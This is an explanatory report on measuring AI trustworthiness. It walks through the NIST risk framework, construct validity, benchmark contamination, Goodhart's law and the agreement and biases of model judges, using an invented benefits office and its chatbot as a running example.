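# How AI trustworthiness is measured in practice

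## What it means to measure AI trustworthiness

AI trustworthiness is the degree to which an AI system deserves the reliance people place on it. Organisations that build or use AI measure it by testing a system before release, monitoring it in use and asking the people it affects what has gone wrong. The results inform decisions about whether to buy, release, repair or switch off the system. The work draws on statistics, software testing, social science and law. Measuring trustworthiness is harder than testing ordinary software, partly because trustworthiness is not a single quantity and partly because much of it depends on the staff who act on the system's outputs and the office accountable for them, rather than on the code.

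### Being trusted and deserving trust

A hypothetical city benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, 1,000 from ineligible people and 9,000 from eligible people. An AI tool reads every application and flags the doubtful ones. Staff review the flags and make every decision to refuse an application. A separate chatbot answers applicants' questions.

A real office would know how many applications its staff rejected, but not the true figure of 1,000. The two numbers differ because staff miss some ineligible applicants and turn away some eligible ones. Much of the difficulty of measurement comes from this difference. The true figure for the invented office is known in advance, so anyone can compare a measurement with it.

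Suppose the staff agree with every flag and report in a survey that they have full confidence in the tool. The survey shows that they trust it. Whether it deserves their trust depends on the tool and how the office runs it, and checking that requires comparing the flags with the applicants' real circumstances. Staff who trust a poor tool will hold up payments to people who qualify, while staff who distrust a good one will ignore correct flags. Raising trust is therefore a doubtful goal in itself. An office that found a serious fault in its tool and published the finding would deserve more trust for doing so, but would probably lose some.

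Applicants use the chatbot, so the office can ask them how it did. They never see the flagging tool, but a wrong flag can delay their rent money. They are affected people, meaning people for whom a system's outputs have consequences, whether or not they use it. A survey of the tool's users would reach the staff but not the applicants.

No observation directly shows whether an AI system deserves trust, so evaluators ask narrower questions, such as whether a tool finds ineligible applications, whether it flags eligible people from one neighbourhood more often than those from another, or whether an outsider could get a chatbot to reveal somebody's file. Each question needs its own evidence, often from different specialists, and a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on another. Evaluators therefore split trustworthiness into properties, or trustworthiness characteristics, and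 then find metrics for each. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number or a grade.

### The seven characteristics

A common starting point for splitting trustworthiness into characteristics is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists the characteristics. The table explains each one in plain words, with a question it would raise at the invented benefits office.

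| Characteristic | Meaning | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job correctly and keeps doing so under real conditions. | Does the tool flag ineligible applications and leave the rest alone? |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | Can a wrong flag leave a family without money for food? |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists attacks and keeps working, or recovers, when something unexpected happens. | Can an outsider pull applicants' data out of the chatbot? |
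| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results. | Do applicants learn that an AI flagged their file? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means. | Can a caseworker see what set off the flag? |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves. | Does the tool read more of a file than it needs? |
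| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system treats people equitably, and those who run it look for harmful bias and reduce it. | Does the tool flag eligible people from one group more often? |

Of the seven properties, NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, since privacy and good documentation do little to improve a tool that flags the wrong people. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others because it is hard to establish whether an opaque system is secure or fair, and harder to keep establishing it as the system changes. But transparency doesn't guarantee any of the other properties, since an office can be entirely open about a bad tool.

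NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means for the user. At the benefits office, a record that the tool flagged a certain file on a certain day provides transparency. An account of how the tool compares declared income with employers' records provides explainability. If the caseworker understands that this applicant's figures differ, perhaps because of a second job, she has an interpretation she can act on.

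NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which makes it hard to summarize in a single score. For example, an assessor might mark a system from 0 to 1 on each characteristic and give it 0.2 for fairness and 0.95 for each of the other six. The average would be 0.84, but if the weakest characteristic determined the result, the score would be 0.2. NIST gives no formula for combining the marks, and they have no common unit, so there is no way to say how much privacy equals a given amount of safety. Reporting the results separately is therefore less misleading than reporting either number.

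NIST accepts that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting, which leaves a loophole. An organisation could improve its weakest result by deciding that the characteristic does not apply. Improving one characteristic can also worsen another. NIST notes that techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness. For example, if the benefits office strips identifying details from its records, the tool might perform worse for a small group of applicants about whom it never had much data. Measurement can show the size of this tradeoff, but how much accuracy to give up for privacy is a choice about values, which NIST asks organisations to make openly and justify.

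### From characteristics to a working process

A list of properties leaves open who checks them, when, and what follows from a bad result. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the work itself, divides that work into four functions:

- Govern sets the policies, roles and lines of responsibility, and runs through the other three.
- Map establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. At the end of it an organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
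- Measure analyses, tests and monitors the risks that Map identified.
- Manage assigns people and money to those risks and chooses a response, which may be to reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.

NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map and to revisit each function as they learn more, but it does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence. Under Govern, the benefits office would make a particular manager accountable for the flagging tool. Under Map, it would record that a wrong flag delays money to someone who may have no savings. Under Measure, it would find out how often that happens. Under Manage, it would decide whether to change the tool, add staff to clear flags faster or go back to reviewing applications without AI.

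Measure 1, the first of the Measure function's four parts, covers the choice of methods. An organisation starts with its most significant risks, picks an approach and a metric for each, and keeps checking whether those metrics are still appropriate. People who did not build the system take part in the assessment. The organisation also documents any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure, which partly closes the loophole above. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the companion Playbook of suggested actions, also recommends a written justification for each omission and a record of the metrics considered but not used. An outsider can then see, for example, that the benefits office did not measure the chatbot's answers in languages other than English, and can dispute the reason.

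Measure 2 covers the evaluation itself and is by far the longest part, with thirteen entries. Seven of them take the characteristics one at a time, in the order of the table. Four others concern how to evaluate. The organisation documents its test materials, protects any human subjects, tests under conditions like those of real use and monitors the system once it is running. Another entry covers the environmental impact of training and running models, which is not one of the seven characteristics. The last covers whether the evaluation methods are effective.

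Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, both known risks and those nobody foresaw. NIST asks organisations to consider how they will track risks that have no metric yet. It also asks them to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include the results in their evaluation metrics. A successful appeal therefore provides evidence about the tool as well as a remedy for the applicant.

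Under Measure 4, organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities on whether the measurements fit the setting and whether the system performs as intended there. A tool can pass a test that has poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may notice the problem sooner than the engineer who wrote the test.

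NIST does not specify in any of the four parts which metric to use or what result is good enough. It leaves metrics and thresholds (values fixed in advance at which a measurement triggers a stated action) to human judgment. Hospitals, banks and benefits offices can therefore all use the framework, but two offices could both follow it faithfully while one accepted twice as many wrong flags as the other. When an organisation says it follows the framework, readers learn about its process but much less about its system.

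### Where the framework stands

NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, after several drafts and rounds of public comment, according to the framework's project page. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. This profile would cover the benefits office's chatbot.

A revision is under way. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that version 1.0 does not specifically mention misinformation. Diversity, equity and inclusion do appear, most plainly in a part of Govern on the make-up of the workforce. The closest match to climate change in the Measure function is the entry on environmental impact.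 The request does not mention any of the seven characteristics, although NIST explains fairness partly in terms of "equality and equity".

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and invited public comment. Version 1.0 is still the latest finished version. US agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", to refer to all AI. The bank supervisor OCC (2026), for example, uses it for credit-decision and customer-service systems. This report uses "AI" from here on.

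Two other documents are often mentioned alongside the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Like the NIST framework, it is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Certification covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is accurate or fair. The EU AI Act of 2024 is law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a benefits office in Lyon using such a system could not opt out. Some of these duties continue after the system is released.

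### Acceptable risk and deserved trust

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that EU lawmakers conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. Under the Act, a provider reduces the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is acceptable, and the system then counts as trustworthy. Laux and his colleagues reviewed research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU's idea of trust was too simple. They doubt that lawmakers can engineer citizens' trust in this way, and they warn that people's trust in AI may not match what the systems deserve.

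The objection also applies outside Europe. NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which each organisation sets for itself. NIST also expects that managing risk will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". The claim about public trust is a prediction about how people will react, and no test of the system could confirm it.

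Defenders of these schemes can argue that no system is free of risk, so somebody has to set a limit, and that it is better to put the limit in writing. Outsiders can then test a system against it and argue that the limit is too lax, which they can't do if they are only told that the system deserves trust. This seems to be a good reason for measuring, but a weaker one for calling a system trustworthy, because the organisation that sets the limit may accept a risk that is unacceptable to those who bear the harm. NIST provides for consulting affected communities during assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the organisation decide how much consultation is needed.

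Suppose the managers of the invented benefits office decide to tolerate wrongly flagging one eligible applicant in a hundred. With 9,000 eligible applicants a month, that is 90 people. Careful measurement can show whether the tool stays within this limit, but whether the limit is acceptable depends on how long those people wait for their money. They had no say in the limit unless the office asked them.

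## Choosing what to measure and which method to use

NIST leaves the choice of metrics to each organisation, so the hypothetical benefits office has to decide how to measure its own concerns. One concern is that the chatbot misstates the benefit rules. If it wrongly tells an applicant that part-time work disqualifies her, she may never apply, and if it gives her the wrong deadline, she may lose a month's money. Counting misstatements is harder than describing the harm they cause, because the office has not yet defined what counts as a misstatement.

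Social scientists have long measured concepts that people define differently, such as democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of task. They adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by a term.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see.
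- The measurement instruments are the materials and procedures that produce the numbers, such as test questions, grading guidelines and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

The framework ends there. An organisation that wants to act on its measurements also needs a threshold.

### Defining a misstatement

Staff at the office start with different ideas of what counts as a wrong answer. A caseworker counts only answers that contradict a rule. A welfare adviser would also count answers that give the general rule but leave out the exception that covers the person asking. The office's lawyer would also count answers that were correct until the rules changed last month. Each view is reasonable, and each would produce a different error rate for the same chatbot.

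After some argument, they agree that an answer misstates the rules if an applicant who acted on it would, under the rules in force that day, lose money or a right, or claim something she isn't entitled to. They then list four signs that a grader can look for: a wrong statement about who qualifies, a wrong amount, a wrong deadline or document, and a missing exception when the applicant has mentioned the fact that triggers it. Wallach and colleagues call such signs indicators, and they consider a definition complete only when it also states how the indicators combine. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they add up the demeaning patterns in each output. Adding would suit the office less well, since an answer with three mistakes may do no more damage than an answer with one. The office instead counts an answer as a misstatement if any of the four signs is present.

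Under this definition, a chatbot that answered every question with "Please phone the office" would score perfectly, because that reply misstates nothing. The office therefore counts non-answers separately.

Wallach and colleagues keep this step apart from the technical work so that more people can take part in it. An applicant with no opinion on a scoring script can still say whether a missing exception matters. They argue that machine-learning researchers often skip the step. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers must decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Wallach and colleagues rely on examples of this kind and do not compare evaluations built with and without the framework. Still, without a definition, each grader would have to decide alone whether a missing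 exception matters.

### Choosing the questions and fixing the limit

The office now needs questions to put to the chatbot, correct answers and instructions for graders. It could look for a metric in NIST's *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, an online catalogue that sorts metrics by characteristic and by stage of a system's life. But a metric listed under the right characteristic may still measure something irrelevant to the chatbot. For example, one entry under security and resilience is the share of viewpoints from which a system misclassifies an object as the class an attacker chose, which doesn't apply to a chatbot that reads text.

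The office draws most of its questions at random from past enquiries, after removing names. Copying questions from its own help page would be faster, but the chatbot probably draws on that page, so the test would make it look better than it is. A random draw will include few questions about rare situations, such as a death in the household, where a mistake could be serious. Caseworkers write extra questions about these situations and report the results separately, because a combined error rate would not reflect the mix of questions applicants actually ask. The number of questions depends on how much uncertainty the office can accept.

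Experienced caseworkers write the answer key. Wallach and colleagues advise giving graders examples and counterexamples, and running pilots to expose ambiguities. If two caseworkers disagree in the pilot about an answer that is correct but hard to follow, the definition may be at fault, and the office revises it.

The office sets the limit before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it would be tempting to choose one the chatbot has already met. It allows at most 2 misstatements per 100 answers to the randomly drawn questions (this figure, like all the office's others, is invented). Whether that is strict depends partly on the alternative. If staff on the phone line misstate the rules in 4 answers out of 100, the limit allows the chatbot half as many errors as staff make, but if they do so in 1 out of 100, it allows twice as many. NIST also suggests pairing limits with corrective steps.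 If the chatbot exceeds 2 in 100, the office will restrict it to the topics on which it did well and send the other questions to staff.

### Checking that the test measures the right thing

A systematic procedure can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) combines ideas from political science, education and psychology into a set of checks on construct validity. Wallach and colleagues apply seven of these checks to generative AI.

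Two of the checks are done mainly by close inspection. Face validity means the test seems reasonable to someone who reads it. A caseworker, for example, might notice at once that no question concerns lodgers. Content validity means the definition covers the important parts of the concept and the instrument follows the definition. For example, if the office's spreadsheet left the column for missing exceptions out of the total, the result could be wrong even if every grade were right.

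Other checks need a second measurement. Convergent validity means that the results agree with those of another sound measure of the same thing. The office could ask a benefits lawyer to regrade a sample under the same definition, and any disagreement would suggest a problem with the grading. Discriminant validity means that the results do not simply follow some different quality. If graders keep marking clumsy but correct answers as misstatements, the test partly measures style. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar fault in some mathematics benchmarks, where scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, even though that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

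The office can also compare its results with events outside the test. If staff already know that misstatements are a common cause of complaints, the office can check hypothesis validity by seeing whether topics with more misstatements draw more complaints. It can check predictive validity by seeing whether those topics later produce more mistaken applications. Consequential validity concerns the effects of the measuring itself. For example, testing only in English gives the chatbot's supplier a reason to improve the English answers first.

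Wallach and colleagues accept that there is no definitive standard for when these checks show a test is "sufficiently valid", but they say the evidence should be stronger when the stakes are higher. They also want evaluators to repeat the checks whenever a test moves to a new setting, so a neighbouring city with different rules could not reuse the office's questions without checking them again.

### Five methods compared

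The office has built a custom test set, which is one of several methods and not always the best. The table compares it with four others.

| Method | What it can show | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring) | How several models compare on the same tasks | Usually the least, since the tasks already exist and software can often grade them | The tasks may not resemble the real work, or the model may have seen them before |
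| Custom test set | How often the system errs on the organisation's own kind of case | Staff time to write, answer and update the questions | It misses situations its writers did not think of, and ages when the rules change |
| Expert red-teaming (specialists try to make the system fail) | That a particular failure is possible, and how to cause it | The time of scarce specialists | It gives no error rate for ordinary use, and finding nothing proves little |
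| Trial with people | What people understand from the outputs and do with them | Recruitment, payment and often months of work | Participants may behave unlike real applicants, and small groups miss rare harms |
| Monitoring in use | How the system behaves under real conditions, including changes nobody foresaw | Continuing staff time, data storage and privacy safeguards | Some harm has already happened, and whatever leaves no record stays invisible |

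What to measure, and how, depends on the decision being made. A benchmark could help the office shortlist models to buy, while its own test set can help it decide whether to release the chatbot. Neither would reveal that a determined outsider can extract another applicant's file, so the office needs red-teamers to test for that. A trial might show that applicants misread accurate answers.

Benchmarks appeal to organisations because they are cheap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as most city offices are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, is more cautious. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deciding to automate grading pushes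 evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The network sees automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, to be used alongside periodic human review. If the benefits office automated all its grading, it might end up measuring only whether deadlines were correct, because a program can check a deadline against the answer key but is less reliable at judging whether a missing exception mattered to a particular applicant.

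### What benchmark scores are worth

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences to 2,189. An AI model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of them. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators concluded.

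Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from easily available data, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence of construct validity.

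Data chosen for convenience can be subtly misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will perform with larger numbers.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer work and the benchmarks that AI companies release themselves. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but only a great many misjudgments could have reduced a majority to 16%.

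Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to construct validity.

The second is harder than it sounds because about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model can be marked wrong even when its answer is correct. Analysing errors can reveal this. If most of the chatbot's "misstatements" turned out to be correct amounts without a pound sign, the office would need to fix its scoring rather than the chatbot.

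Guidance for people who run benchmarks, rather than build them, is newer. In January 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff. It covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it, the draft advises evaluators to keep comparisons between models fair, test under conditions like those of real use and control costs. It also advises them to document their settings, look for bugs, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. Qualified claims may matter most to buyers, because a supplier's marketing is unlikely to mention that a model's high score came from exam questions.

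The Princeton researchers approve of the draft's structure but object that it concentrates too much on what a model can do and too little on whether it does so every time. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Two chatbots with the same error rate can pose different problems. If one always misstates the rule on lodgers, the office can block that topic, but blocking topics won't help with one that misstates a different rule each day. A single run cannot distinguish the two, so the Princeton team ran each task five times.

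### Contamination

The text a model is trained on may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores as a leaked exam paper would. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They discuss the case of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, where models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new but similar questions.

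Developers can also overfit to a benchmark even if the model was not trained on its questions. When many teams try many techniques and keep those that raise the score on a well-known test, they gradually select methods that suit that test. Removing leaked questions from the training data does not prevent this.

Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether test items have been exposed before and keeping some of them private. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a closed platform where NIST tests models on unreleased data. Data providers supply a dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on them. Model providers submit their models and see how they compare with others. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The platform opened with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it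 in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video events, so the benefits office would learn nothing about its chatbot from them. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's items by hand where possible. Outsiders cannot do this when the items are secret, so they have to trust that whoever holds the questions chose them well. For its own test set, the office can compromise by keeping the live questions from the supplier, letting an independent adviser read them, and publishing old ones after replacing them.

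### When a proxy becomes a target

Many measurements rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. Jacobs and Wallach describe a proxy that failed in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system. To estimate each claimant's monthly income, the system added up the wages that arrived during a one-month period starting when the person claimed. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in one period. The system would then take the monthly wage to be £2,000 and reduce the benefit. Each payment would be recorded correctly, but the wages that arrive within a period are a poor proxy for a monthly wage when paydays move.

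Software companies face a similar problem when they measure how much AI helps their programmers. Suppose AI raises a team's coding activity by 180% but its software releases by only 30%. A manager who measured only coding activity would greatly overestimate the gain. Releases are a better proxy, but an imperfect one, because a program that nobody uses has little value.

A proxy can also become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the chatbot misstates the rules in 5 of 100 test answers, all of them about self-employment, and the supplier's payment depends on getting that number below 2. The supplier could correct the answers, or it could make the chatbot send every question about self-employment to the phone line. The second option would bring the error rate to zero, but self-employed applicants would get no answer from the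 chatbot. The office would notice only because it counts non-answers separately.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) discusses the law and presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, in place of a standard list of tests. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods and testing in the real world. Marks, a risk adviser, expects organisations to turn even this framework into a checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. Using several measures makes gaming harder, but a supplier that knows them all can still tailor its system to them. Changing the questions regularly probably helps more, though it makes one year's result harder to compare with the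 next.

### The case for a single trust score

Executives may reasonably ask for one number that covers all seven characteristics. City officials choosing among twenty chatbots cannot keep 140 results in mind. A published formula for combining the results at least lets people dispute how they are weighted, which is harder if each official weighs them privately and perhaps inconsistently.

NIST has experimented with combining results in an index called CoRIx, part of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. CoRIx brings disparate measurements together in a tree, a technique that NIST (2025) calls transparent and customisable. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the inputs include expert annotation and feedback from human testers, and that evaluators can examine parts of the tree in detail. A reader who doubts the summary can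 therefore look at the measurements behind it, which an average alone does not allow.

The ranking that any such formula produces depends on its weights, and no test could establish which weights are correct. If chatbot A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for privacy, and chatbot B scores 0.7 and 0.9, then B wins by 0.80 to 0.75 with equal weights. But if accuracy counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 0.81 to 0.76. A single score also gives suppliers a single target, which makes it a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. The Princeton researchers point out that aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries learned decades ago not to rely on one performance number.

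The office would do better to set a minimum for each characteristic and reject any chatbot that falls below one, so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for leaking applicants' files. It can then rank the remaining chatbots by a weighted score, with the separate results printed beside it.

### Recording the gaps

The office can apply a minimum only to the characteristics it has measured, and it will not have measured all of them. Those it has not measured, and the reasons why, belong in the record that NIST recommends. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark creators to publish the full checklist and explain every item they skip. Marks suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation ask "What didn't we test?", which is a useful question when the evaluation comes from a supplier.

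In one of its record's two entries, the benefits office explains that it will not test the chatbot's answers in Somali this year, because it has no Somali-speaking caseworker to write the answer key. It also names the people who bear the risk, directs them to a telephone interpreter in the meantime and sets a date to review the decision. An advice centre with Somali-speaking staff could read the entry and offer to help.

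The office also cannot count the people who read a wrong answer and never applied. They appear only in the chat logs, where they look like any other visitor, and spending more on testing would not identify them. The entry therefore states that the misstatement rate measures wrong answers, not lost claims, and it lists a survey of local households as the nearest substitute for counting those claims.

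## Scoring outputs and stating the uncertainty

The benefits office now has test questions, an answer key and a limit of 2 misstatements per 100 answers. It still has to grade the chatbot's answers and work out how far the measured error rate could be from the true one. The two rates can differ because a grader can mark a correct answer wrong, and because a few hundred answers can contain more or fewer misstatements than the chatbot usually makes.

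### Rules, people and model judges

The simplest grader is a program that compares each output with an answer key using a fixed rule, so the same output always gets the same mark. This works for deadlines and amounts but badly for free text. Some common metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an output shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Rent from a lodger counts as income", the answer "Rent from a lodger never counts as income" would score very well despite meaning the opposite, because it contains every word of the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises these metrics for capturing the wording of medical text and not its correctness.

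A caseworker would notice the "never" immediately. But experts are slow and expensive, get tired, and disagree with each other more often than their employers tend to assume.

Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, an AI model that grades the outputs of an AI system. The office could give one the question, the chatbot's answer, the answer key and the four signs of a misstatement, and ask it to pass or fail the answer. The judge could grade thousands of answers overnight, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, and it may get the same things wrong as the chatbot.

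### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting any grader, the office can check how often that grader agrees with another. Suppose two caseworkers grade the same 100 answers. Each marks 10 wrong, but only 5 of those are the same answers. Both mark another 85 right, so they agree on 90% of the answers.

That sounds good, but two people who each marked 10 answers wrong at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark an answer wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and right in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders have filled:

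kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. A grader who passed every answer would also agree with the first caseworker 90% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on how common wrong answers are, so the same grader can get a lower kappa on a test set with few of them. The office should publish the underlying counts alongside kappa.

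### When experts disagree for good reasons

Careful graders can still disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on answers from medical chatbots. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the harshest graders would have changed little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But the missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

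In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three AI models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, but the difference came from three answers on points the regulation doesn't cover. On the other 12, the two groups were about equally consistent. The models' agreement on the three disputed answers doesn't establish a correct grade, because the regulation gives no rule to grade them against.

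When human raters disagree, evaluators usually treat the majority vote as the truth, which can lead them to choose the wrong model as a judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) used five commercial models to rate whether online comments were toxic. With the usual method, which requires each human rater to choose a single option, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they found by allowing for several reasonable ratings. They recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

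At the benefits office, the caseworkers should first find out why they disagree. If the question doesn't say whether the lodger is a relative, they can add that fact and grade again. If one of them has misread a rule, they can correct the grade. If the rule supports two readings, the office should keep both grades. Suppose 3 answers in 100 are wrong on both readings and 4 more are wrong only on the stricter one. The office can then report an error rate of 3% or 7%, depending on the reading, and ask its lawyers to settle the rule. Applicants probably need the rule settled more than the evaluators do, since caseworkers who read it differently will also decide claims differently.

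### How well model judges agree with experts

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model judges. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across the 13 studies they compared, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10 studies. On one dataset, agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In another study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

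The largest comparison on general-purpose tasks, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two answers, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, because the 85% excludes pairs that people had called a tie. A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across the judges.

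A judge can also agree well with humans overall but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of the three reached a kappa of 0.74, about the same as the best single judge, but its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The benefits office should therefore check its judge separately on each of the four signs of a misstatement.

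### Known biases of model judges

Model judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three in the worst case. The researchers had hidden the models' names, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, so the judges may be responding to a familiar style. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study can compare the judges only with each other.

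Stricter criteria do not eliminate a judge's bias toward its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The simplest precaution for the benefits office is to choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot.

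The order of the answers also matters when a judge compares two of them. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the test but strongly favoured the answer in one position. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Swapping the order and grading again reveals this bias.

The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, but Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. The second result doesn't prove bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers while one preferred shorter ones, which suggests that each judge should be checked separately for length bias.

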